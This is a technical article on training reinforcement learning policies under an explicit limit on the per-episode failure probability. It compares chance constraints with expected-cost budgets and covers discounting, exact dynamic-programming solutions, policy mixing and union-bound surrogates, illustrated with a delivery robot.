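# Training policies under an explicit limit on the probability of failure per episode

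## What a limit on failure probability per episode requires

Reinforcement learning trains software, called the agent, to act by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that chooses an action from what the agent observes, to increase the total reward. Today the policy is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. An episode is one complete run of the task, from a starting state to its end. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode.

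Plain reinforcement learning maximizes only the average return, so training tends to produce a policy that takes a dangerous shortcut if doing so yields a high enough return on average. One remedy is for the designer to define a failure event, such as entering an unsafe state at any step of the episode, and set a failure limit δ, the largest acceptable probability that an episode contains that event. A policy's failure probability p is the share of episodes that would contain the failure event over an unlimited number of runs.

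Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels along a pavement. Each delivery is one episode of 100 steps, the reward is for fast delivery, and a state is unsafe if any part of the robot is in the roadway. The designer sets δ = 0.001, so at most one delivery in a thousand may include an unsafe state. A robot that makes 40 deliveries a day and is exactly at this limit still fails once every 25 days on average, and a fleet of 100 such robots has four failures a day. Over 1,000 deliveries, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

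The limit applies to the finished policy. Preventing failures during training, such as the robot driving into the road while it is still learning, is a separate problem known as safe exploration. Some researchers set it aside by assuming that training happens in simulation. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) makes this assumption explicitly.

### The problem in symbols

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The robot's state would include its position and speed and the whereabouts of nearby pedestrians. Write Sₜ and Aₜ for the state and action at step t, and r for the reward. The designer's problem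 is then:

maximize over θ: E[ r(S₀, A₀) + r(S₁, A₁) + … + r(S₉₉, A₉₉) ]

subject to: P( Sₜ is unsafe for at least one t from 0 to 99 ) ≤ δ

The second line is a chance constraint, which requires that an event have at most a stated probability. It is joint because it covers all 100 steps together. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, express the same condition as requiring the state to stay in a safe set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. They call a policy that meets it "(1 − δ)-safe". The probability is taken over everything random: the starting state, the environment and the policy's own choices, if it randomizes.

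Reducing the failure probability p below the limit does not make a policy better. A policy with p = 0.0009 and one with p = 0.00001 are equally acceptable, and the one with the higher return is preferred.

Gradient-based training climbs a single objective, while this problem has an objective and a constraint. The standard device for merging them is a Lagrange multiplier λ, a price per unit of constraint violation. The algorithm maximizes

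expected return − λ × (p − δ)

Suppose the robot had only two policies to choose from, a fast one with expected return 10 and p = 0.005, and a careful one with expected return 9.9 and p = 0.0008. The fast policy gains 0.1 in return and adds 0.0042 to the failure probability, so it scores higher only if the penalty λ for a failure is below 0.1 / 0.0042, or about 24. Nobody knows this threshold before training, so a fixed λ is a guess, and Chen and colleagues point out that in general no fixed value is sure to reproduce the solution of the constrained problem. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this difficulty when they trained a humanoid robot to squat. A fixed penalty did about as well as their constrained method once they had the right weight, but that weight varied a great deal from task to task.

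The alternative is to adjust the penalty λ during training. The algorithm raises λ when the estimated failure probability p is above δ and lowers it when p is below δ, but never below zero. If λ settles, its value is roughly the return gained per unit increase in δ, so a large λ is a sign that meeting the limit greatly reduces return.

### Early history

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance constraints in a 1959 paper on optimization under uncertainty. A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with a stated probability when requiring it in every case would be impossible or ruinous. Miller and Wagner extended the method to joint constraints in 1965. For sequential decisions, the standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, in which the constraint is on an expected total cost.

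Geibel and Wysotzki (2011, first published in 2005) brought the two lines together for reinforcement learning in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. Their motivating case was a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure passes a threshold. The return is the plant's yield, and it seemed wrong to them to measure an explosion that might kill people on the same scale. They also had a practical objection to giving failure a large negative reward, which was that the designer cannot tell from the size of the penalty how large the resulting risk will be. So they defined risk as the probability of ever entering an error state, and maximized the return while keeping that probability below a threshold. Variance of the return, a common measure of risk at the time, would not have worked, because in their test problem a policy that headed for the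 error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goals.

Their larger experiment used a problem from process engineering, controlling a feed tank upstream of a distillation column. The outflow had to stay near a target while the tank level and two concentrations stayed within set ranges at every time step, with a stated joint probability. Li and colleagues had solved a simpler version in 2002 by assuming linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. The learning algorithm needed only simulated episodes and did not rely on either assumption.

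Most later work still followed Altman and constrained an expected cost, partly because it is mathematically convenient. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) explains that an expected total cost is linear in how often the policy visits each state and action, so a small problem with known transition probabilities becomes a linear program. Chen and colleagues suspect that another reason was the lack of a ready formula for the gradient of a joint failure probability, which policy-gradient methods would need to constrain that probability. Benchmarks then helped establish this practice. In 2019, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration and released Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks with a cost signal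 alongside the reward.

### How an expected-cost budget differs

An expected-cost budget requires the average total of a safety cost per episode to stay below a threshold. With a cost of 1 for each step in the road, the budget is on the average number of unsafe steps per delivery. Compare two policies:

- The grazing policy clips the kerb for a single step in 5% of deliveries. Its average is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 unsafe steps.
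- The stranding policy gets stuck in the road for 50 steps in 0.1% of deliveries. Its average is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 unsafe steps.

Any budget on unsafe steps would either allow both policies or rule out both, even though their failure probabilities are 0.05 and 0.001, a 50-fold difference. Only the stranding policy meets the robot's limit. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) likewise criticizes expected cost for treating infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones.

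The chance constraint is not always the stricter of the two. If the stranding policy got stuck for 80 steps instead of 50, it would average 0.08 unsafe steps per episode and exceed a budget of 0.05, but its failure probability would still be 0.001. A limit on p restricts how often failure happens, but not how long or severe each failure is. A designer who fears one long blockage of the road more than fifty brushes with the kerb therefore needs a different constraint, or at least a different definition of failure.

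The budgets in common use are far looser than one failure in a thousand episodes. Wagner and colleagues give 25 per episode as the usual threshold in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same threshold in every environment. In *CRAX*, a newer GPU benchmark, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) count a policy as safe when its average cost per episode is below 25. Several CRAX tasks last 1,000 steps. If each unsafe step costs 1 (some tasks weight the cost or scale it by depth), a policy can be in an unsafe state for about 25 steps of every episode and still pass, even though its failure probability is 1. In a 100-step delivery, the same proportion would be two or three steps in the road every time.

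An average of 25 unsafe steps per episode means failure in at least 2.5% of episodes, which is 25 times the robot's limit. The rate is that low only if the policy packs its unsafe steps into as few episodes as possible, each one unsafe from beginning to end. Trained policies also tend to use nearly all the unsafe steps they are allowed. On the easiest level of Point Goal, a CRAX navigation task, five of the seven safety methods finished with an average cost within 0.2 of 25.

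One batch of policies can have a lower average cost than another and still fail more often. Wagner and colleagues report both average cost and the share of episodes without violations. In the Car Circle task, where a simulated car must circle without leaving a boundary, one method averaged a cost of 27 with 91% of episodes free of violations, while another averaged 18 with 81%. In Swimmer Velocity, a task with a speed limit, one method averaged 0.87 with 98% of episodes free of violations, while another averaged 0.14 with 90%. The results vary far too much across the five training runs to rank the methods by these figures, but the figures do describe the policies that were actually trained.

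The same paper also compares several established methods trained with a cost limit of zero and with a limit of 15. In Swimmer Velocity, raising the limit reduced the share of violation-free episodes from 99% to 0.1% for constrained policy optimization, a widely used method, and none of the four methods retrained with the higher limit exceeded 1%. The effect was weaker in the harder Point Goal task, where one method's share rose from 79% to 82%.

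Wagner and colleagues go further than a limit on p, arguing that when a violation is catastrophic, no amount of it is acceptable and the required failure probability should be exactly zero. They also object that a positive threshold mixes up the specification of the problem with a tuning parameter, since the level of violation at which learning can progress ranges from well below 1 in some tasks to about 17 in others. This second objection is good against cost budgets but weak against δ, because "one episode in a thousand" means the same in every task with the same definition of failure. The first depends on whether zero is attainable. Geibel and Wysotzki thought that in general it is not, and a robot on a pavement full of unpredictable pedestrians is a fair example. Wagner and colleagues' own method had a violation in 32% of episodes in Point Goal. A zero limit also causes trouble when the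 penalty weight λ is adjusted during training, because the estimated violation can never be negative and so λ can never come down.

### A cost that equals the failure probability

The difference between the two kinds of constraint comes from the cost, and a different cost removes it. Charge the robot 1 at the step where it first enters the road, and 0 at every other step, including any later steps in the road. The total C for a delivery is then 1 if the delivery contains a failure and 0 if it does not, so

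E[C] = 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

Limiting this first-failure cost to 0.001 is the same as requiring p ≤ 0.001. The grazing policy now has a cost of 0.05, and the stranding policy has a cost of 0.001.

Geibel and Wysotzki prove this for the case in which error states end the episode. They add a state in which nothing further happens and assign a cost of 1 to the move from an error state into it. Each failing episode therefore incurs this cost exactly once. If the robot drives on after touching the road, the state must also record that a failure has already happened, or the algorithm would add the cost again.

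Some statements in the literature seem to contradict each other because they refer to different costs. Mestres and colleagues say that probability constraints and expected-cost constraints are not equivalent, which is true when every unsafe step incurs a cost. They show that a sufficiently tight budget on such a cost guarantees the chance constraint, because the probability of any unsafe step is at most the sum of the probabilities for each step (the union bound). However, satisfying the chance constraint does not guarantee that the budget is met. Lu and Yi say that chance constraints break the linear structure that makes expected-cost problems tractable. They define failure as a total cost above a threshold, which cannot be determined from the current state alone, and they recover a step-by-step recursion by adding the remaining budget to the state.

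The two forms also coincide when δ is zero and costs are never negative, whatever the cost per unsafe step. An average cost of zero then requires a cost of zero in essentially every episode. Wagner and colleagues use this to turn their requirement of no failures into an expected-cost problem that existing algorithms accept.

### What discounting does to the first-failure cost

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually discount rewards and costs by multiplying those at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Wagner and colleagues and Tomilin and colleagues both use 0.99, a common value. Discounting is mostly harmless for rewards, but it breaks the first-failure cost's equality with p, because a failure at step t then counts as γᵗ instead of 1.

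In a 100-step delivery, a failure on the last step (t = 99) has a weight of 0.99^99, or about 0.37. A robot that fails only on that step, with p = 0.0027, has a discounted cost of 0.0027 × 0.37, or just under 0.001. It therefore meets the limit while failing 2.7 times as often as permitted. If first failures were spread evenly over the 100 steps, the average weight would be 0.63 and the true p could reach about 0.0016. As Geibel and Wysotzki note, the discounted risk can never exceed the true risk, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. Discounting also creates a bad incentive, because a policy can lower its measured cost by delaying failures as well as by avoiding them. The problem is worse in longer episodes, since a failure at step 1,000 has a weight of about 0.00004.

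Geibel and Wysotzki discounted the risk to help their algorithm converge. The algorithm combines return and risk into one weighted score. In a finite problem with a fixed weight, it is guaranteed to converge if both parts use the same discount factor below 1, but with different factors it may oscillate. They therefore learned with the discounted risk and checked the limit against the undiscounted risk. In a small grid problem, the discounted and undiscounted versions produced the same policy. Mestres and colleagues found that discounting worked better in their robot experiments.

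Mestres and colleagues calculate how much discounting weakens the guarantee for a related constraint, which counts every unsafe step and discounts both the count and the limit on it. With the robot's 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the guarantee weakens from 0.001 to about 0.0017, which they correct by shrinking the limit by the same factor. A similar correction works for the first-failure cost. Every failure has a discounted weight of at least 0.37, so limiting the discounted cost to 0.00037 guarantees p ≤ 0.001. This limit is stricter than necessary for policies that fail early. If all of a policy's failures come at the first step, it must keep p below 0.00037. Discounting only the reward is cleaner if the algorithm tolerates it, because a delivery has a fixed number of steps and the undiscounted cost can never exceed 1.

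### Choices that change the meaning of δ

Two papers can both use a threshold on safety and be limiting quite different things. The formulations above differ as follows.

| Work | Quantity under the limit | Discounting of the safety cost | Starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geibel and Wysotzki | Probability of ever entering an error state | None, with a discounted variant for learning | Each state in a chosen set |
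| Chen and colleagues | Probability of leaving the safe set at any step | None | Average |
| Mestres and colleagues | The same probability; a per-step cost in the experiments | None in the definition; present in the experiments | Average |
| Lu and Yi | Probability that total cost exceeds a threshold | Yes | Average |
| Tomilin and colleagues | Expected total cost | Yes in the definition; none in the reported results | Every state in the definition; average in the results |

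**Per-step and per-episode limits.** A limit of 0.001 on each step is much weaker than a limit of 0.001 on the whole delivery. If the robot has an independent 0.001 chance of entering the road at each step of a 100-step delivery, about 9.5% of its deliveries include a failure (1 − 0.999^100). At the same average rate per step, p can be as low as 0.1% if the unsafe steps are concentrated in a few deliveries, or as high as 10% if no two occur in the same delivery. Because a per-step figure leaves p uncertain by a factor of 100, a designer who cares about deliveries should state the limit per delivery.

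**The limit can apply to the average over starting states or to each starting state.** Suppose the robot serves ten routes equally often. It fails with probability 0.0001 on nine of them and 0.0091 on the tenth, which has a narrow pavement. The average is exactly 0.001, so the policy meets an average limit of 0.001, but people on the tenth route face about nine times that probability of failure. The average also depends on the mix of routes. If the narrow route grows from 10% to 30% of deliveries, the average rises to about 0.0028 even though the policy is unchanged.

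Applying the limit separately to each starting state removes both problems, but such a limit is harder to meet. Geibel and Wysotzki's grid problem is a small example. It has 36 squares, 11 of them error states, and the agent slips in an unintended direction on 21% of moves. They required a risk of at most 0.13 from each of the other 25 squares. The policy with the highest value had an average value of 0.46 but broke the limit from two squares. The policy with the lowest risk met the limit from all 25 and had an average value of 0.442. But 0.13 is a generous limit. No policy would have met a limit of 0.001, because from a square beside the error states a single slip in the wrong direction is already more likely than that. Anyone who wants a strict limit from every start therefore has to choose the set of starts carefully.

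Defining a constraint for every state is also no use if the test doesn't check it that way. Tomilin and colleagues state their constraint for all states but judge a policy by its average cost over 128 evaluation episodes, which could easily hide a starting state from which the policy does badly.

So far a single step in the road has been enough for failure. Lu and Yi instead add up costs over an episode and count it as a failure only if the total exceeds a threshold d. This suits quantities such as overloads in an energy system, where a small excess is tolerable but a large one is not. The change in definition can also reverse which policy fails more often. Under the original definition, the grazing policy fails 50 times as often as the stranding policy. If failure means more than 10 unsafe steps in a delivery, the grazing policy never fails, while the stranding policy still fails in 0.1%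 of deliveries.

Discounting here changes which deliveries count as failures, which it does not do with the first-failure cost. Suppose d = 1, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and γ = 0.99. Two unsafe steps at the very start of a delivery add up to 1.99, which exceeds d and is a failure, but the same two steps at the very end add up to 0.74, which is not. So p itself changes with γ, and a designer who reuses the reward's γ = 0.99 for the cost redefines failure without meaning to.

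## Exact solutions in small problems, and how they use the permitted failures

In a small problem with known transition probabilities, a computer can find the exact best policy under a failure limit. Few real robots operate under those conditions, but exact solutions show what behaviour the constraint produces when there is no approximation or training error, including some that is unwelcome.

Most of this work comes from control theory, where the designer minimizes a running cost such as time or energy. That cost is the negative of the return and is unrelated to the safety cost in an expected-cost budget.

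### Why ordinary dynamic programming fails

Dynamic programming works backwards from the end of the episode. For each state at the last step, the algorithm finds the best action and stores its cost. It then moves one step earlier and picks the action that minimizes the immediate cost plus the expected stored cost. This method is valid only if the current state and time step contain all the information relevant to choosing an action.

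With a joint chance constraint, the best action may depend on whether the robot has already failed, even when its position, speed and surroundings are the same. Suppose the robot is on the pavement at step 60. If it has already been in the road, the delivery counts as a failure whatever happens next, so a shortcut across the road does not increase the probability of failure. If it has not been in the road, the same shortcut could turn a good delivery into a failure.

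The limit itself also causes a difficulty, because it applies to an average over everything that can happen from the start. Suppose that roadworks send the robot left or right with equal probability, and that its failure probability is 0 on the left and 0.002 on the right. The average is 0.001, so the policy is acceptable, but a check on the right-hand branch would reject it. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, ask which penalties on the safety probability the backward recursion can handle. Their condition is that the penalty on an average must equal the average of the penalties. A linear penalty meets this condition and may be the only kind that does. A hard limit fails it, because it amounts to no penalty up to δ and an infinite one beyond. Wang and Gros get round this by adding a whole function to the state, which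 they admit makes the computation much harder.

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, found a simpler repair. They replace the hard limit with a price λ and add a single bit b to the state:

b₀ = 1 if S₀ is safe, otherwise 0

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ if Sₜ₊₁ is safe, otherwise 0

The bit b drops to 0 at the first unsafe state and stays there. At the end of the episode, it is 1 exactly when no failure has occurred, so its average final value is 1 − p. Ordinary dynamic programming then works on the extended state.

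The bit at most doubles the number of states, and the half with b = 0 has to be solved only once. After an episode has failed, only cost matters, so the best actions are those of the lowest-cost policy, whatever the value of λ.

### Finding the best policy step by step

Schmid and colleagues begin with two checks. If the cheapest policy already has p ≤ δ, it is the answer. If even the safest policy has p above δ, there is no answer. Otherwise they proceed as follows:

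1. Choose a value of λ and give a reward of λ to every episode that ends with b = 1.
2. Use dynamic programming to find the policy that minimizes expected cost − λ × (1 − p).
3. Compute that policy's p. If it is above δ, λ was too low, and if not, λ was high enough. Discard the half of the range that this rules out, try the midpoint of the rest, and repeat.
4. When the range is narrow enough, take the policies from its two ends. One is slightly too risky and the other meets the limit. Draw one of them at random before each episode, with probabilities that make the average p exactly δ.

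Halving the range in this way is called bisection, and it works because raising λ never produces a policy with a higher p. It also relies on knowing each policy's p exactly, so λ must change more gradually when training from sampled episodes.

Suppose there are only two policies. Policy A has a cost of 10 and never fails, and policy B has a cost of 2 and fails in 1% of episodes. With δ = 0.001, only A meets the limit. In step 2, A scores 10 − λ and B scores 2 − 0.99λ, so B is selected if λ is below 800 and A is selected if λ is above 800.

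The search range starts at 0. Its upper end is the cost difference between the safest and the cheapest policy, divided by the margin by which the safest policy meets the limit, which here is 8 / 0.001 = 8,000. The midpoints 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 all produce A, then 500 and 750 produce B, and the range closes in on 800. No value of λ produces a policy with p = 0.001, because neither policy has that p. Drawing B in 10% of episodes does give it:

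p = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

cost = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

The mixture uses the whole limit, and its cost per episode is 0.8 lower than A's. Schmid and colleagues prove that after M halvings, the mixture's cost exceeds the optimum by at most a quarter of the starting range divided by 2^M. Here, 20 halvings reduce that bound to about 0.002.

### Why mixing closes the duality gap

Each policy is a point on a chart with failure probability on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical axis. Choosing between two policies at random, with the right probabilities, gives any point on the straight line between them. If the designer allows all such mixtures, the lower edge of the attainable region, called the trade-off curve, is convex.

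This matters because minimizing with a fixed weight λ is like raising a straight line, with a slope set by λ, until it touches the points from below. The line cannot reach a point that sits in a dent. Suppose a policy C has a cost of 9.5 and fails in 0.1% of episodes. It meets the limit and has a lower cost than A, but no λ selects it. At λ = 800, A and B both score −790 and C scores −789.7, which is slightly worse. At any other λ, either A or B beats C by more.

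The loss has a name. For any λ, the minimum of cost + λ × (p − δ) over all policies is a lower bound on the cost of meeting the limit. The duality gap is the distance between the best such bound and the lowest cost that a permitted policy can achieve. In the example, the best bound is at λ = 800:

- A: 10 + 800 × (0 − 0.001) = 9.2
- B: 2 + 800 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 9.2
- C: 9.5 + 800 × 0 = 9.5

If the designer has to pick one of the three, the best acceptable choice is C, with a cost of 9.5, and the gap is 0.3. Mixing A and B lowers the cost to 9.2 and closes the gap. Schmid and colleagues prove that mixing closes the gap in general, and that two deterministic policies are always enough because the chart has only two dimensions. Sometimes one is enough. For example, if C had a cost of 9, it would lie below the line from A to B and be the best choice on its own.

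### Results in simulated problems

Schmid and colleagues' main test used a simulated vehicle that moves across a plane at constant speed under random disturbances. The cost at each step is the vehicle's squared distance from a central point. They divided the plane into a 50 × 50 grid, allowed eight headings, and required a 90% chance of staying in the safe area for the whole run. They compared their method with a 2015 method by Ono and colleagues, which applies a penalty λ at every unsafe step instead of once per failed episode. With both methods tuned to 90% safety, the average cost over 150 runs was 7,260 for the new method and 7,580 for the older one.

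The difference in cost was larger, at 4,122 against 5,822, when the cheapest states were made unsafe and the required safety was lowered to 60%. In a fishery model, the aim was to catch as much as possible over 100 steps with a 75% chance of never letting the stock fall below a critical level. The new method caught 130.13 units, against 121.69. All three tests permit failure in at least 10% of episodes, so they are weak evidence of the method's benefit at a limit of 0.1%.

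Bisection only approaches the optimum, but *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) finds it exactly with two linear programs when there are finitely many states and actions. On a coarse grid of 11 × 11 cells, the safest policy for a similar vehicle stayed safe in 94.7% of runs at a cost of 11.87, while the optimal policy at 90% safety had a cost of 3.63. In a second task, the vehicle had to reach a target with 60% probability, and the optimum was a mixture of two policies. One succeeded 64.04% of the time at a cost of 13.57 and the other 51.72% of the time at a cost of 10.45. The mixture succeeded 60% of the time at a cost of 12.55.

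These answers are exact only for the gridded model. When Schmid and colleagues ran the 90% policy in the original continuous model, it failed in 13.65% of 10,000 runs instead of 10%. An error of that size would make a limit of 0.1% meaningless. A finer grid reduces the error, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The method also needs episodes of fixed length. For tasks that never end, *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes computing a policy without conservative approximations as an open challenge.

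### How optimal policies use the permitted failures

Whenever lowering the probability of failure also lowers the best achievable expected reward, the optimal policy's failure probability p equals the limit δ. A designer who sets δ to one in a thousand as the worst tolerable rate therefore gets a policy that fails at that rate.

After the first failure, the optimal policy ignores safety. In the vehicle test, the policy from Ono and colleagues' method left the forbidden area as fast as it could after straying into it, while the optimal policy continued through because b was already 0 and only cost still mattered. In the fishery, the optimal policy went on to catch whatever remained of a collapsing stock. Likewise, once a wheel had touched the roadway, an optimal delivery robot would drive there for the rest of the trip whenever that was shorter, turning one step of contact into a long drive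 among cars.

The optimal policy may also let some runs fail to avoid the high cost of safe actions. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) give a one-step example in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. Doing nothing has zero cost and always fails, while trying has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required success rate is 25%, the only optimal policy is to try half the time. They also simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target without hitting an obstacle in 60% of runs. The standard optimum often left the robot close to where it started. In a layout with a narrow slit between obstacles, the average cost was 0.68 for failed runs and 16.23 for successful ones.

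Schmid and colleagues had already called such policies "controversial" in 2023. In their view, the formulation suits tasks that restart from the same state very many times and in which the constraint no longer matters once broken. Parcel delivery meets the first condition but not the second, since a robot that stays in the road after its first failure can still cause a crash.

At δ = 0.001, deliberate failure saves little. The robot can abandon at most one delivery in a thousand, which at a cost of 10 per delivery saves at most 0.01 on average, unless the abandoned deliveries would have had exceptionally high costs. Risky shortcuts save far more. Policy B fails in only 1% of its runs, so the robot can use it for a tenth of its deliveries and save 0.8. Strict limits therefore make deliberate failure rarer, and the simulations at 60% success exaggerate it. But the low rate will not do much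 to reassure an operator who learns that a robot drove into traffic to lower its cost.

### Why a plan that is optimal at the start may not look optimal midway

After the random draw in the mixture of A and B, a robot that has drawn B has a failure probability of 0.01, ten times the limit. A robot that has drawn A gives up performance to be safer than the limit requires. Neither A nor B would be the best choice if the limit of 0.001 were applied from that moment on.

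The same thing happens without a draw. Suppose a policy has a failure probability of 0.0005 in each half of the delivery. If the robot reaches step 50 without a failure, its remaining risk is about 0.0005, so half the limit appears unused. An operator who recomputes the plan with a fresh limit of 0.001 will accept more risk in the second half, and the total for the delivery rises to about 0.0015. If the operator recomputed at every step and each new plan put all its risk into the next step, the limit per delivery would turn into the much weaker limit per step.

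The original plan stays optimal if the penalty on failure, λ, is held fixed. If the plan is optimal for λ = 800 at the start, continuing with it is optimal for λ = 800 from every later state. The limit δ does not carry over in this way, because it applies to the failure probability averaged over all branches, including those the robot did not take. A system that replans during an episode should therefore keep λ and not reimpose δ.

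### Flipping-based policies

In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue for randomizing under a different limit. From every safe state, the probability of staying safe for the next T steps must be at least 1 − δ. They prove that some optimal policy needs no more than a weighted coin toss between two actions in each state, with the actions and the weighting depending on the state.

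The proof resembles the argument for mixing whole policies. In a given state, each action has an expected return and a probability of staying safe, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. Randomizing over actions averages those pairs. The best permitted average lies on the edge of the region the pairs span, where two actions suffice. The theorem assumes that dynamics and rewards are continuous, and that the worst state of an episode has zero probability of lying exactly on the safety boundary. If δ is 0, a deterministic policy is enough.

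In their numerical example, a point must reach a goal beyond two circular danger zones. At a violation rate of 17% of runs, the deterministic policy went round both zones and averaged a reward of 0.87, while the flipping-based policy sometimes went through the gap between them and averaged 1.83. Once the permitted rate exceeded about 22%, the deterministic policy could use the gap too, and the flipping-based policy lost its advantage.

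For larger problems, Shen and colleagues apply the limit to the average over starting states. Under the theory, they then need to mix two complete policies with fixed weights. They train a policy at each of several limits with an existing algorithm, then use a linear program to select the best pair and the weights. On the Safety Gym task PointGoal2, they trained policies with constrained policy optimization and a variant of it, using cost limits from 40 to 180 and five random seeds. Mixing raised the return wherever each extra unit of permitted cost added more return than the last, and made no difference elsewhere. Results were similar with two other algorithms and on a second task, CarGoal2, using three seeds.

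This is weak evidence about a limit on p. The Safety Gym constraints were loose budgets on expected cost. Shen and colleagues measured how often collisions occurred within windows of 3, 10 and 30 steps, but 25 trajectories are far too few to detect a failure rate of 0.001.

Their implementation also chooses between the two policies at random at every step, whereas the theory for fixed weights assumes one draw per episode. With one draw per episode, the overall failure probability is exactly the weighted average of the two policies' failure probabilities. Switching at every step does not guarantee this. For example, if policy A passes a lamp post on the left and policy B passes it on the right, a robot that keeps switching between them may hit it.

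### What the remedies give up

A designer may object to randomizing how much risk a pedestrian faces, and permit only deterministic policies. *On the Optimal Deterministic Policy Learning in Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Yi, Lu and Wu, 2026) finds the best one by estimating the transition probabilities, simulating every deterministic policy, discarding those that appear to break the limit, and keeping the best of the rest. With 4 actions and 10 states there are about a million policies to simulate, and with 50 states about 10^30. The number of samples the method's guarantee requires also grows with the inverse square of the smallest margin by which any policy meets or misses the limit.

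The restriction also raises the cost, from 9.2 to 9.5 in the example with policy C, and bisection on λ would not find C. It still allows deliberate failure, because a deterministic policy can tie failure to a chance event outside the robot, for example by having the robot drive into the road whenever the pavement is blocked.

The renewed limit of Shen and colleagues addresses plans that look wrong midway. If T covers a full episode, the original limit applies at the start and again in every safe state along the way. After the roadworks, the robot on the right-hand branch would have to reduce its failure probability from 0.002 to 0.001. The resulting policy performs worse, and there may be no solution, for example when a cyclist swerves towards the robot and every available action briefly has a failure probability above 0.001. Shortening T makes the condition easier to meet but weakens the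 guarantee for the episode. With T = 10, a 100-step delivery could fail with a probability of almost 1%. The condition also applies only in safe states, so it does not constrain behaviour after a failure.

A separate penalty for later harm addresses that. Since the state already contains b, the designer can penalize every unsafe step after the first failure while leaving the limit on p unchanged. The robot then has a reason to get out of the road. The drawback is that someone must decide how many seconds of delay a further step in the road is worth, which is the kind of exchange rate that a failure limit was meant to avoid. At a strict limit this drawback is small, because the penalty applies in at most 0.1% of deliveries and setting it too high does little damage.

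Ono and colleagues' method uses λ as the penalty for every unsafe step. This is less satisfactory, because one number then has to control both how often failures happen and what happens after them. In the fishery, the resulting policy protected the stock until near the end and then chose actions that would crash it.

In their 2026 paper, Schmid and colleagues also propose minimizing only the cost of successful episodes. They argue that if a quadcopter crashes, it doesn't matter how much battery it saved. But if only failed episodes were left out, a robot on a high-cost delivery could avoid the cost by crashing. Their version therefore allows any high-cost episode to be left out, safe or not, as long as the safe episodes still counted make up the required share of all episodes.

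In the layout with the slit, this reduced the average cost of successful runs from 16.23 to 14.31. The average over all runs rose from 9.46 to 11.39, mostly because failed runs were now real attempts, with an average cost of 6.75. The state had to include the cost so far, which multiplied the number of grid cells by 225. A neural network trained on the same objective did not learn to use the slit, and its successful runs cost 16.30, about the same as under the standard formulation.

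## Conservative constraints from the union bound

Exact solution methods need known transition probabilities and a small state space. Designers who train neural networks from sampled episodes usually have neither, and most constrained training algorithms accept only a safety cost that adds up step by step. They therefore often replace the chance constraint with a surrogate constraint that is easier to optimize. A surrogate is conservative if every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the chance constraint.

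### Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps

Let N be the number of unsafe steps in a delivery. N is at least 1 if the delivery fails and 0 if it does not, so its average cannot be smaller than the failure probability:

p = P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] = P(S₀ is unsafe) + P(S₁ is unsafe) + … + P(S₉₉ is unsafe)

This is the union bound, or Boole's inequality, and it holds however the unsafe steps depend on each other. Any policy with E[N] ≤ δ therefore has p ≤ δ. For the delivery robot, the surrogate allows an average of one unsafe step per thousand deliveries.

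The union bound gives an ordinary expected-cost budget. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the threshold is 0.001 instead of the 25 that is usual in benchmarks. Existing algorithms for such budgets work without modification.

The first-failure cost also adds up over the steps and equals p exactly, but it requires the state to record whether a failure has already happened. Although the count of unsafe steps gives only an upper bound on p, it needs no such record and gives the learner more information. Mestres and colleagues found that learning tended to stall when the constraint scored each episode only as safe or failed, possibly because that signal is sparse, and they used a cost per unsafe step in their robot experiments instead. A delivery robot that spends three steps in the road then has a lower cost than one that spends thirty, even though both deliveries failed.

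### Where the conservatism comes from

The average of N splits into two factors:

E[N] = p × (average number of unsafe steps in a failed episode)

The second factor is how many times stricter the surrogate is than the chance constraint. If a robot that enters the road stays there for ten steps on average, E[N] ≤ 0.001 requires p ≤ 0.0001, which is ten times stricter than the designer asked for. With the stranding policy's 50 steps, only one delivery in 50,000 could fail. Training can also meet the budget by shortening the stays, since a robot that leaves the road within two steps is allowed to fail in 0.05% of deliveries.

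If failure ends the episode, the number of failures N can only be 0 or 1, so the union bound is exact. Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram modelled a Mars landing this way in *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach to the Architectural Analysis*. A lander that comes down on a hazard enters a permanent failure state, and the limit applies only to the final state, so each failure counts once. In reinforcement learning, however, ending episodes early can give the robot a reason to crash. If it receives a penalty for every second of delay, it can avoid the remaining penalties by crashing.

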